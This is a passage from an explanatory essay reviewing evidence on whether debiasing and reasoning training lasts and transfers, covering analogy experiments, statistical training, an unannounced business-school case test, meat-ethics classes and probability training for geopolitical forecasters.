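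The settings also differed. The review team wrote in *Know of any randomised trials teaching debiasing in schools*, a request for studies on the forum LessWrong, that earlier reviews had covered games and videos and that theirs would look at schools and universities. Morewedge and colleagues paid volunteers $30 to train alone in a cubicle, so the volunteers probably concentrated more than most students do in lessons.

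People may do better on a test of confirmation bias because they have learned how to solve one type of problem. In a classic example, people see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Someone who learns to look for the card that could break the rule can solve every problem of this type.

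The game taught three of the six types of confirmation problem on the test. Immediately after training, players improved as much on the untaught types (d = 0.79) as on the taught ones (d = 0.78). But people have no stake in whether a rule about cards is true, and the review describes a harder problem, in which students understand confirmation bias and still look for information that supports what they already believe.

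Mayenson Bremnes, Betrancourt and Sander (2026), in *Overcoming cognitive biases to develop students' critical thinking skills*, taught 92 fifth-grade pupils about three errors over 12 weeks. The pupils got better at distinguishing correlation from causation in every version of the test, and at countering confirmation bias in two versions. All these results most plausibly mean that people can fairly quickly learn how to test a hypothesis, but that this doesn't make them much more willing to test their own beliefs.

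### Do professionals benefit as much as students?

Most of this evidence comes from students, who may have more to learn than experienced professionals or may be more used to taking tests. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained more than half of the people who assess national risks, such as floods and terrorism, for one European government. They gave the same training to master's students in related subjects. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed tests before and after the training.

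The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture on biases and a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had used the same case as an unannounced test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts among analysts and students, but it remained common. After training, analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions and students to more than 45 percent. The study had no untrained group, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

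The analysts started out less biased than the students, on general problems as well as on questions about risk. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected the analysts' advantage to disappear on general problems. The result is also hard to square with the view of the educational psychologist John Sweller, quoted by EducationHQ, that people think critically about a subject because they know a lot about it. The government may have picked people who were already careful thinkers. Knowing about biases doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because although nearly half the analysts had come across the subject before, prior knowledge had no significant effect on people's first scores.

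Stoycheff's *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention* describes a randomised trial of short videos with 1,038 participants. Everyone watched a scene that invited a biased judgment, and the trained group then saw an extra segment that put the scene in a different light. The effect was larger for teachers (d = 0.51) than for students (d = 0.11), and students benefited only if the subtitles were in their native language. Some of the gain may reflect what viewers learned about that particular scene.

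Software architects, who decide how the parts of a computer system fit together, can be tested more realistically because they can discuss systems they have built. Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025), in *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, recruited pairs of people who had worked on the same system. After a pilot, the main experiment had eight pairs of students and eight of practitioners. One randomly chosen member of each pair attended a one-hour workshop while the other took a break. The workshop taught people to list several solutions and to name at least one drawback and one risk of each. Later, each person spent up to half an hour alone with a researcher, thinking aloud about how to improve the system.

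Researchers who did not know who had attended the workshop then classified the arguments. On average, 50 percent of untrained participants' arguments were biased, compared with 23 percent of trained participants'. Signs of anchoring and excessive optimism fell significantly. Signs of confirmation bias fell from an average of 3.3 per person to 2.2, but with so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

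Practitioners showed more bias than students in this study, the reverse of the result for risk analysts. Borowa and colleagues suspect that practitioners were attached to their systems, which they had spent years building and had to sell to customers, whereas students could freely criticise old coursework. One practitioner dismissed a possible redesign, saying that he and a colleague had already defined the system. The risk analysts answered a questionnaire and had no work of their own to defend.

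The scoring also favoured the workshop. Researchers counted a statement as anchored if the speaker recommended a solution without giving reasons or considering alternatives, and the workshop had taught people to list alternatives. Participants who followed its instructions would be scored as less biased even if they chose the same solution as before. The experiment did not measure whether their redesigned systems were any better.

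## Do reasoning lessons last and carry over to new problems?

Reasoning lessons can last for weeks or months, but people often fail to use them on problems that look different from the ones they practised. In the best-known experiments, people remembered the lesson but did not realise that it applied.

### Rectangles and triangles

Schools once justified Latin and geometry partly by the theory of formal discipline, which holds that learning abstract systems of rules improves reasoning about everyday life. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether practice carries over even between similar tasks. They had people guess the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. People became much more accurate with long practice, but their guesses for other shapes improved less, and some people's did not improve at all.

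Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only as far as two tasks share "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can compare a triangle with it. A correction can also be a shared element. Someone who finds out that he always guesses too low can add a little to every guess, whatever the shape, and one participant seemed to carry over a correction like this. Debiasing courses try to teach a similar rule about the direction of one's own errors, which is useful on many subjects.

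Commercial brain training depends on much wider transfer, since customers practise remembering sequences of sounds and pictures in the hope of getting better at other things. The six-week trial of memory exercises found little evidence of such transfer. But this is only weak evidence against lessons on ideas such as opportunity cost, because brain training is meant to strengthen a mental capacity rather than teach an idea.

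Researchers disagreed for a century, partly because they meant different things by "far" transfer. *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, by Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, proposes nine dimensions for specifying how far a lesson has transferred. Three concern what people learned: how general the skill is, what change in performance researchers look for, and how much people must remember unaided. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time since the lesson, the purpose, whether people work alone or with others, and the medium, such as speech or writing. Didau, who writes about teaching, gives the example of pupils who can use what they learned in a history lesson in a new place, the exam hall, but can't apply their skill with historical sources to a literary text, which belongs to a different subject.

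Barnett and Ceci judged the evidence for transfer substantial under some conditions, but found that researchers had not tested the critical conditions for many of the main questions. Conditions can change even when the subject stays the same. For example, a shop owner taking a course on second-order thinking may study price wars with classmates, from written exercises, to pass a test. Three months later, a supplier mentions over the phone that a rival is struggling. The place, time, purpose, people and medium are all different from those in the course.

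### A tumour and a fortress

A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that only the tumour receives enough radiation to be destroyed.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used this puzzle to test whether people can borrow a solution from another subject. Only 8 percent of students found the answer unaided. Another group first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The mines on the roads to it explode under a large force but not a small one, so he divides his army into small groups that take different roads and arrive together. These students knew that the story might help and could look back at it. Of them, 76 percent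 suggested converging rays, although about a quarter of their answers were incomplete.

In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what seemed to be a study of recall. The students then tried the tumour puzzle. Eleven of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint solved it, compared with three of the 15 who were not told. Two of those three said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well, so the difference came from noticing that it was relevant.

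Gick and Holyoak tested whether students would notice the connection more easily if they already had the puzzle in mind. They let 20 students work on it for ten minutes, gave them the fortress story to memorise, and then returned them to the puzzle. Seven solved it at that point without a hint, which was no better than the result for students who had read the story first. Someone facing a hard decision could likewise read about the concept that would help and not make the connection.

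Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that the hint made a significant difference. She suggests that using an analogy is much like remembering to carry out an intention, such as posting a letter on the way to work. People who forget to post a letter usually still know that it needs posting. Similarly, according to *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, students often learn a concept but don't realise that it applies in a new context.

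People can notice an analogy and still reach a bad answer. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down a road one after another, ten went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, which would not work because the healthy tissue would receive the same treatment as the tumour. Even reading the general's solution seemed to narrow students' thinking. Those who had read it proposed an average of 1.2 other ideas for treating the tumour, compared with 2.1 among students who had read no story.

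### Why two examples are better than one

A typical description of a mental model states a principle and illustrates it with a story. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested something very similar by giving people one story and having them summarise it, or adding a statement of the principle or a diagram. None of this helped people much in solving a new problem. When people read two stories and described what they had in common, they often worked out the general principle in doing so, and those who described it well were more likely to solve the problem. Adding a statement of the principle or a diagram was very helpful when people had two stories.

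*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) tested how long this benefit lasts. Its second story was about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water all at once. In the groups with a delay, people also worked on an unrelated study before seeing the tumour puzzle. The last column includes people who needed a hint.

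| What people did with the stories | Delay before the puzzle | Solved without a hint | Solved in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read two, without comparing them | None | 16% | 74% |
| Compared two | None | 47% | 68% |
| Compared two | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two | One week | 7% | 47% |
| Compared three, with detailed questions | One week | 74% | 91% |

Comparing two stories tripled the success rate when people got the puzzle immediately afterwards. The advantage disappeared when they got it after half an hour and an unrelated questionnaire, although most could still solve it once they had a hint. After a week's delay, people solved it without a hint only slightly less often. Catrambone and Holyoak therefore attribute the loss more to the change of context than to the passage of time.

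The last group did much better, partly because of the questions. People asked only how two stories are alike mention things like a hero who saves the day. The detailed questions directed their attention to the goal, the obstacle, the method, and why it mattered that the soldiers or the water arrived together. The researchers also reworded the puzzle to mention rays reaching the tumour "all at once", which echoes the stories. An earlier experiment suggests that the rewording helped a great deal. With detailed questions and an extra practice problem, 53 percent solved the reworded puzzle without a hint, but only 18 percent solved the original.

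Real problems don't usually come with helpful wording, and the last group in the table had only 23 students. Still, this is the most encouraging result for teaching a general concept. It suggests teaching opportunity cost through several cases that look nothing alike, such as an evening's overtime, an empty shop floor and a hospital's operating theatre, and having students explain what the cases have in common.

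Comparison also helps with more realistic tasks than the tumour puzzle. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) found that it helped novices who were learning negotiation strategies. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier study in which management students who compared cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle in a bargaining exercise as students who only read the cases.

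Aczel and colleagues also describe its use on a problem about buying a company. The company will be worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller knows its present value. Suppose every value from nothing to £100 million is equally likely. If the buyer offers £60 million, the seller will accept only when the company is worth £60 million or less. Its average value is then £30 million to the seller and £45 million to the buyer, who loses an average of £15 million on each purchase. Every other positive offer also loses money on average, so the best offer is zero. Fewer than one person in ten sees this. People did better after working out the differences between two other games that also depend on the rules and on what other players do.

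### What is left after two, four and twelve weeks?

The tumour puzzle has one clever solution, but many mental models are rules for weighing evidence. Psychologists have studied one of these rules, the law of large numbers, especially closely. Under this law, a large sample is a more reliable guide than a small one, so a shop owner should trust a year of sales figures more than one good week.

*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) reports that people used statistical reasoning more often and better after brief laboratory training in the rule. The improvement extended to problems about lotteries, slot machines and athletes. In *Teaching reasoning*, Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) took this as grounds for optimism, because most psychologists had doubted that abstract rules could be taught at all.

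In 1991 Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from one of two subjects, then tested them on both. Immediately after the lesson, people did equally well on either subject. Two weeks later, they did better on the one they had studied. Researchers who test for transfer only on the day of the lesson could miss this difference.

Fong and Nisbett still considered the effects of training largely independent of subject matter. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was statistically significant but objected that most students did not apply the training to the problems. If training raised the share of students who used a rule from 20 to 40 percent, the effect would be large even though most students would still not be using it.

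Aczel and colleagues tested training by comparison after a longer delay. They randomly assigned 154 Hungarian university students to one of two training groups or to no training. The trained students attended a three-hour session on ten biases. For some biases, they heard a presentation with examples and advice. For the others, they first had to discover what several stories had in common, then recall or imagine making the error themselves and plan how to avoid it. The two groups differed in which biases were taught each way. Everyone took an online test the day before the training and a different version four weeks after it.

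By then the training had no detectable effect on framing, anchoring, overconfidence, outcome bias or the sunk-cost fallacy (the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it). The only improvement was on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as trusting small samples too much. Students who had compared stories about these errors improved significantly more than untrained students (p = 0.007), but not significantly more than students who had only heard the presentation (p = 0.21), so the trial is weak evidence for the comparison method itself.

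These results may understate the benefits of training. The test had only one question for each bias, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Three hours is also not long to cover ten biases. The semester-long critical thinking class had much more success with sunk costs.

Aczel and colleagues also asked the students whether they had made any everyday decisions differently because of the training. Fifty-eight percent of those who had compared stories about the statistical errors said yes, versus 32 percent of those who had only heard about the errors. These answers may be unreliable, because students who have worked hard on a method have reason to remember using it.

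Korteling and colleagues selected 12 of 52 candidate studies for their review, all of which measured bias at least two weeks after the training. Eleven of these used games or videos, and most concerned the same few biases that interest military intelligence analysts. Several studies found that improvements lasted eight or 12 weeks, and playing a game twice often worked better than playing it once.

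Some of that improvement probably comes from retaking the test. In one experiment, people who had watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than just after watching it. People who had played a game improved more, so retaking the test cannot explain all of their improvement. The advantage of games over videos was less stable, and in a second experiment by the same researchers, no game was still ahead of the video after 12 weeks.

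Korteling and colleagues counted transfer as real only if people behaved better in a realistic situation unlike the training, without knowing they were being measured. Only one of the 12 studies tested this, and it found a benefit. Korteling and colleagues call the benefit marginal, but they misread the study's main result. The likelihood of choosing the worse answer fell by 19 percent, which they took to mean that 19 percent of students benefited. Overall, they concluded that there is not enough evidence that debiasing will substantially help people make better decisions in real life.

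The misreading does not undermine that conclusion, since a single study would be weak grounds for confidence even if its result were good. But Korteling and colleagues left out six studies because those studies tested only near transfer, and they also excluded work that aimed to improve reasoning more generally, including Fong and Nisbett's. Their search therefore shows how rarely researchers have tested debiasing under realistic conditions, but it is much weaker evidence on whether people can carry a statistical rule from one subject to another.

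### Is critical thinking a skill, or does it come from knowing a subject?

John Sweller doubts that anyone can teach critical thinking as a general skill. According to EducationHQ, he has argued that there is no evidence any teaching method does this. He thinks critical thinking depends only on knowledge of the subject and inborn ability. On this view, a shop owner who wants to make better pricing decisions should study pricing rather than general reasoning.

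Michael Noetel, whose team reviewed the 54 debiasing trials, disagrees. He told EducationHQ that schools can and should teach students to make sound decisions, and that this requires showing them how decisions go wrong. He thinks cognitive biases are the most predictable ways decisions go wrong.

The small average gain in those trials counts against Sweller's claim that there is no evidence at all, but a better score on a test of biases is not the general skill he doubts. Critical thinking courses cover more than biases, but their average effect is also small, surprisingly so according to Aczel and colleagues' summary of earlier research.

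Evidence from university education supports part of each view. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on statistical reasoning, conditional logic and spotting when two possible causes are mixed up. Training in psychology and in medicine had large effects. Those students had spent years acquiring knowledge of a subject, as Sweller would recommend. But psychologists and doctors constantly draw conclusions from uncertain evidence about people, and the rules they learn for doing so also apply to everyday events. A rule such as the law of large numbers is itself knowledge, and it is useful wherever chance plays a part.

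Gick and Holyoak's students had memorised the general's solution, but most did not apply it until somebody mentioned the stories, so knowledge alone was not enough. Sweller could reasonably reply that one story is not much knowledge, and that the students who compared three stories did better because they knew more about that type of problem. Even so, a teacher can convey such knowledge with examples from warfare and firefighting, and students can then use it in medicine.

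Sweller's case is stronger for decisions that depend on particular facts that no general course teaches, such as whether a rival can afford to match a price cut. A trial could distinguish between the two views by giving half of a group of experienced shopkeepers a course in general reasoning, then testing all of them on pricing and on a subject none of them know. If Sweller is right, the course should make little difference to scores on either test.

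## Do people use the lesson when nothing reminds them of it?

An unannounced test is stricter than a course exam because nothing hints at which lesson to use. Fong and colleagues showed how much a hint can help. They asked people why a travelling businesswoman who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she returns. One good explanation is that a single meal is a small sample, and she was probably lucky the first time. Only 5 percent of students who had never taken a statistics course gave an answer of this kind. In another version, a businessman in Japan who can't read the menu drops a pencil on it and orders the nearest dish. Half of the untrained students who read this version mentioned chance. Most decisions lack a cue like the pencil, which made it obvious that luck was involved.

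People who know they are taking a test may also try harder than usual, or give the approved answer without believing it. Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by being observed a Hawthorne effect. An unannounced test makes this much less likely.

### A race on a cold day

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes an unannounced test at HEC Paris, a French business school. The school offered 318 graduate students a free session with the computer game about a missing neighbour, and told them it could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". All but two volunteered, and each chose a session within a 20-day period.

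Each of the three degree programmes also had its students solve Carter Racing, a business case based on the Challenger launch, in an ordinary class. The case was not on the syllabus, a different teacher ran it, and nobody connected it with the game. The researchers renamed it so that students could not find the solution online. Students who had already played the game counted as trained and the rest as untrained. Excluding 26 students who might have seen the case before left 182 trained and 108 untrained.

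In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a large, certain cost. Racing is the better choice if the engine is unlikely to fail, but a failure would be very expensive. The day is cold, and the student has two graphs. One shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, and looks inconclusive on its own. The other shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Together they show that the engine is almost certain to fail at that day's temperature, so withdrawing is the better choice.

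To see why both graphs are necessary, suppose the engine failed in three cold races and three warm ones, and survived 20 warm races and no cold ones. It then failed in every cold race but only 3 of 23 warm ones. The first graph hides this difference because it shows only the failures, three in cold weather and three in warm. A student who already wants to race can easily stop there, which is why the researchers used the case to measure confirmation bias.

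Of the trained students, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the untrained. Racing was the wrong choice, so most trained students still got the decision wrong. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the game changed the decision of about one student in seven, though by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 24 percentage points.

The published article says that trained students were "29% less likely" to choose the worse option. So does the accepted manuscript by Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. But their own percentages give a smaller figure:

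(72.2 − 58.8) / 72.2 ≈ 0.19

The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science's journal website now gives the figure as 19 percent, without noting the change. There appears to be no formal correction. The association's news item, *Debiasing Your Decisions*, still gives 29 percent.

### Were the early volunteers better decision-makers anyway?

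Students chose their own sessions, so this was not a randomised trial. Those who signed up for early sessions may have been keener or more careful. The trained group scored higher (2.44 against 2.18) on a three-question test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an answer that seems obvious. Students took this test after the case, so the difference may have existed before the game, or the game may have caused it.

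Sellier and colleagues adjusted for cognitive reflection, grades, gender, work experience and command of English, and the effect of training barely changed. Neither cognitive reflection nor grades predicted who would race, so differences in those can't explain much of the result. The researchers also compared students who had played just before the case with students who played just after it. These students should be more alike than the full groups, so the gap between trained and untrained students should shrink if it came from differences between people who sign up early and people who sign up late.

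| Students compared | Trained who raced | Untrained who raced | Number of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58.8% | 72.2% | 290 |
| Played within three days of the case | 48.0% | 72.7% | 94 |
| Played within two days | 48.0% | 76.0% | 75 |
| Played within one day | 50.0% | 85.7% | 50 |

The gap grew instead, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation. But the three narrower comparisons are not independent, because each includes the students in the row below it. Judging from the percentages, the last row includes only 14 untrained students, 12 of whom raced. The main analyses also didn't adjust for degree programme, although some programmes probably had a larger share of trained students than others because they took the case on different dates. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance, so we can't rule out that they chose the most favourable comparisons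 afterwards.

The game may simply have made students more cautious, which happened to be right in this case. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that confidence didn't account for the effect, but that doesn't rule out caution, because being unsure of a decision is different from avoiding risk. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have been a better check.

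The students' written reasons are inconclusive. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07). But although the game teaches players to look for evidence against their first idea, trained students didn't give significantly more arguments against racing, and they paid no more attention to temperature. They seem mainly to have found the case for racing less convincing, though people may also write down reasons that fit a decision they have already made.

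The effect seemed to last, but the group with the long delay was too small to show that it had not faded. Of the 57 students who had played at least 43 days before the case, 63.2 percent raced, which was not significantly more than the 56.8 percent of those who had played within 11 days of it. By a rough calculation, the 63.2 percent doesn't differ significantly from the untrained students' result either.

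After the case, most students also filled in questionnaires on two other biases covered by the game. The trained group did better on both (d = 0.50 and 0.63). The effect on the case was smaller, about 0.33 on the same scale. This difference is consistent with research on transfer, because the questionnaires were closer in form to the training than the case was.

Despite its flaws, this study is good evidence that a lesson can come to mind, or at least influence a decision, without a reminder. It is much weaker evidence about managers with something to lose. The students didn't own the engine and hadn't spent years building the team, and the earlier workshop experiment with software architects suggests that such attachments make bias harder to avoid.

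### A phone call about baseball

Fong and colleagues had already avoided self-selection in 1986 by randomly assigning when to test each student. They randomly selected 193 men from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, and telephoned half in the first week of term and half in the last. The interviewer said she was conducting a campus survey about sports. She began with real opinion questions, such as what colleges should do about recruiting violations, and no student voiced any suspicion.

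She then asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best new player of the season, usually does worse in his second year. A typical answer was that he is resting on his laurels. Regression to the mean is a statistical explanation, since a player who wins the award has probably had an unusually good year. At the start of term, 16 percent of students gave a statistical answer, and at the end 37 percent did.

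Another question was why the best batting average is around .450 after two weeks of the season, even though nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. A statistical answer is that a player can be very lucky over a few games but not over a hundred. The share of statistical answers rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The course made no difference on two other questions. One was whether the better of two squash players should choose a five-point or a one-point tiebreak. Luck is less likely to decide the longer one. For the other, students had to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues could not explain why the course didn't help with these.

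On the two questions where the course helped, it led about one student in five to think of chance when nothing in the conversation suggested statistics. That is a real benefit, but it took a whole term, and most students still explained the rookie's decline without mentioning chance. The experiment didn't test whether the benefit lasted after the course ended, because the second round of calls came while students were still taking it.

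Sport is also a fairly easy subject for statistical thinking, because results come as numbers and people know that teams have lucky days. In earlier research by the same group, slightly more than half of answers were statistical when the problems were about things like sport and exam results, but only about a quarter were when the problems were about personal impressions, such as whether a student would like a course. A manager judging a job candidate from one interview faces the second kind of problem.

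### Do people make different everyday choices?

Explaining a rookie's bad season doesn't involve making a decision. *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, by Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), is closer to the claims made for popular mental models because it covers rules for making choices, such as ignoring sunk costs and counting opportunity costs.

For example, someone bored half an hour into a £12 film should ignore the £12 and leave if they would rather spend the next 90 minutes having dinner with a friend.

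Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett studied people who already had extensive training in these rules and also randomly assigned beginners to a brief lesson. Training affected both groups' reasoning and self-reported behaviour. The result for beginners is more useful because of the random assignment, since people who choose to study economics may already have thought this way.

However, people who have learned that it is rational to leave a bad film may report leaving more films because they do leave more, or only because they are more likely to remember or mention it. To tell which, researchers need a record that doesn't depend on what people say.

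### Lunch after an ethics class

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used campus food receipts to find out whether philosophy students changed what they ate after a class on the ethics of meat. Cokelet and Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research had found that philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors do but report eating about as much meat.

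The study covered four large classes with 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. About half the students read a ten-page argument against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with the option of watching a film about factory farming. The others did the same with an argument about giving to charity. The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone would look at their purchases.

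Before the class, 52 percent of purchases of at least $4.99 (a cutoff meant to exclude most snacks) contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 percent among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent among those who had discussed charity. Many students seem to have bought meat slightly less often, though few if any became vegetarians. The change lasted at least several weeks.

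The study has several weaknesses. Assignment was close to random in the spring classes but less so in the autumn ones. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, so students may have responded to the teacher more than to the argument. Schwitzgebel and colleagues originally planned a different test, giving students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Students used only a third of the vouchers, and in each group 10 percent of those who used one bought a vegetarian meal. The researchers added the analysis of receipts later, so they could not register it in advance.

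Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer did register the analysis in advance for their 2023 follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. This time everyone in three philosophy classes discussed meat, and the comparison group came from outside those classes. Meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of all purchases among the 113 philosophy students with receipts, and stayed at about 30 percent among the 226 other students. It also fell among students whose teaching assistants ate meat. Among students who saw a film about factory farms, it fell from 30 to 21 percent. Among those who only read and talked, it fell from 30 to 25 percent, a drop that was barely statistically significant.

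Students in the follow-up had more reason to think about their meals than students in the first study. At the end of the discussion, the teaching assistants invited them to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and read out a statement that the research concerned their opinions and food choices. The students still did not know about the receipts.

Jalil and colleagues gave economics students at Occidental College about 55 minutes of teaching on meat, climate change and health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then seemed to return to its old level by the end of the year. But records of more than 100,000 meals over three years show a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal.

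Other attempts to persuade people to eat less meat have been less successful. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, in which Green, Smith and Mathur summarise their review of the most rigorous randomised trials, concludes that no approach is well validated. *Can we do useful meta-analysis?* discusses two critical evaluations of that review, and calls the review useful but says it has important limitations. The university classes may have worked better because students spent most of an hour discussing an argument, or because Californian students were unusually open to it.

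These classes show that a short lesson can change real choices, but it is easy to notice when a lesson about meat applies. Seeing a burger at the next lunch counter can remind a student of the discussion. Opportunity cost has no such reminder, because what a person gives up is usually out of sight. The classes also taught a conclusion about one kind of choice, whereas a mental model is supposed to help people reach their own conclusions about many kinds. Whether buying less meat is a better decision depends on whether the moral argument is right, which can't be determined from receipts.

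The receipts are still useful for judging other studies, because they show how far people's choices can differ from their stated plans. In the follow-up, some students agreed that they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month. Meat still made up 17 percent of their purchases after the class, compared with 26 percent among students who had not agreed. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found in three randomised trials that even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate. A trial of sunk-cost training would therefore be more convincing if it checked, for example, whether people cancelled gym memberships they no longer used, instead of asking whether they would.

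## Does training in probability make forecasts more accurate?

Forecasting is a convenient test of decision training because predictions can be checked against what happened, without anyone grading the reasoning. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence agency ran a tournament in which volunteers predicted world events. One competing team gave a random share of its forecasters less than an hour of training in probability, and those forecasters scored better for months afterwards. Researchers now disagree about whether the trained forecasters got better at forecasting or only at choosing which questions to answer and when.

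### How the Brier score works

The tournament used the Brier score. On a yes/no question, the scorer takes the gap between forecast and result for "yes" and again for "no", squares both gaps and adds them. If p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, the score is:

2(1 − p)² if the event happens

2p² if it doesn't

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone who says 90 percent. The score is 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Someone who says 50 percent scores 0.5 either way. Some researchers count the error on only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these figures.

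Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a shop owner believes there is a 70 percent chance that a rival will match a price cut. Reporting 70 percent gives an expected score of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98), where lower is better. Exaggerating to 90 percent raises it to 0.50 (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62).

Percentage improvements in Brier scores sound larger than they are. A drop from 0.30 to 0.27 is a 10 percent improvement, but for an event that happened, it corresponds to a forecast of 63 percent instead of 61 percent. That difference changes a decision only if the threshold for acting falls between the two forecasts. An owner who cuts prices only when the rival is at least 62 percent likely to do nothing would cut them at 63 percent but not at 61, while an owner with a 50 percent threshold would cut them in both cases.

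### An hour on reference classes, averages and updating

The agency, IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity), had five university-based teams compete. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could start at any time and revise their forecasts as often as they wanted. They received a fixed payment regardless of their accuracy. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

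AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. Training alone had a far smaller effect, as those margins reflect everything the project did, including putting people in teams, grouping the best performers together and combining forecasts statistically.

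The probability course took about 45 minutes and included questions to check people's understanding. The Berlusconi question can illustrate its main ideas, using made-up numbers. A forecaster first looks for a reference class, a group of similar past cases. If 10 of 50 prime ministers in comparable trouble lost office within three months, the starting estimate is 20 percent. The forecaster then averages this with other estimates. If the estimate from a statistical model is 30 percent and the estimate from a panel of experts is 40 percent, the average of the three is 30 percent.

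Finally, the forecaster updates the estimate as the time left shrinks. If Berlusconi is still in office after two of the three months, the chance that he leaves in the last month should be about 11 percent, assuming the risk is the same each month. The course also warned about overconfidence and confirmation bias.

This was a serious attempt to teach the elementary probability that Munger recommended and measure its use on real events. But applying the lesson was easier here than in everyday life, because the website asked for a probability every time, which was a strong reminder of the lesson, and forecasters could reopen the course material throughout the year.

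### Four years of small gains

In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,600 people to probability training, a course on imagining different scenarios, or no training. They also varied whether people worked alone, saw a summary of other people's forecasts, or worked in teams. People with probability training were more accurate than untrained forecasters in both of the first two years. The table gives some average Brier scores for questions open for at least a month.

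| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, in teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, in teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

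Training made people who worked alone slightly more accurate at every stage while a question was open. In the second year's teams, it helped only in the middle of that period, perhaps because team members could already pick up good habits and information from each other.

Scores improved much more with time than with training. In the first year, training improved the first-week scores of people working alone by 0.04. Untrained people's scores improved by 0.13 between the first week and the last, presumably because they had more news to go on by then.

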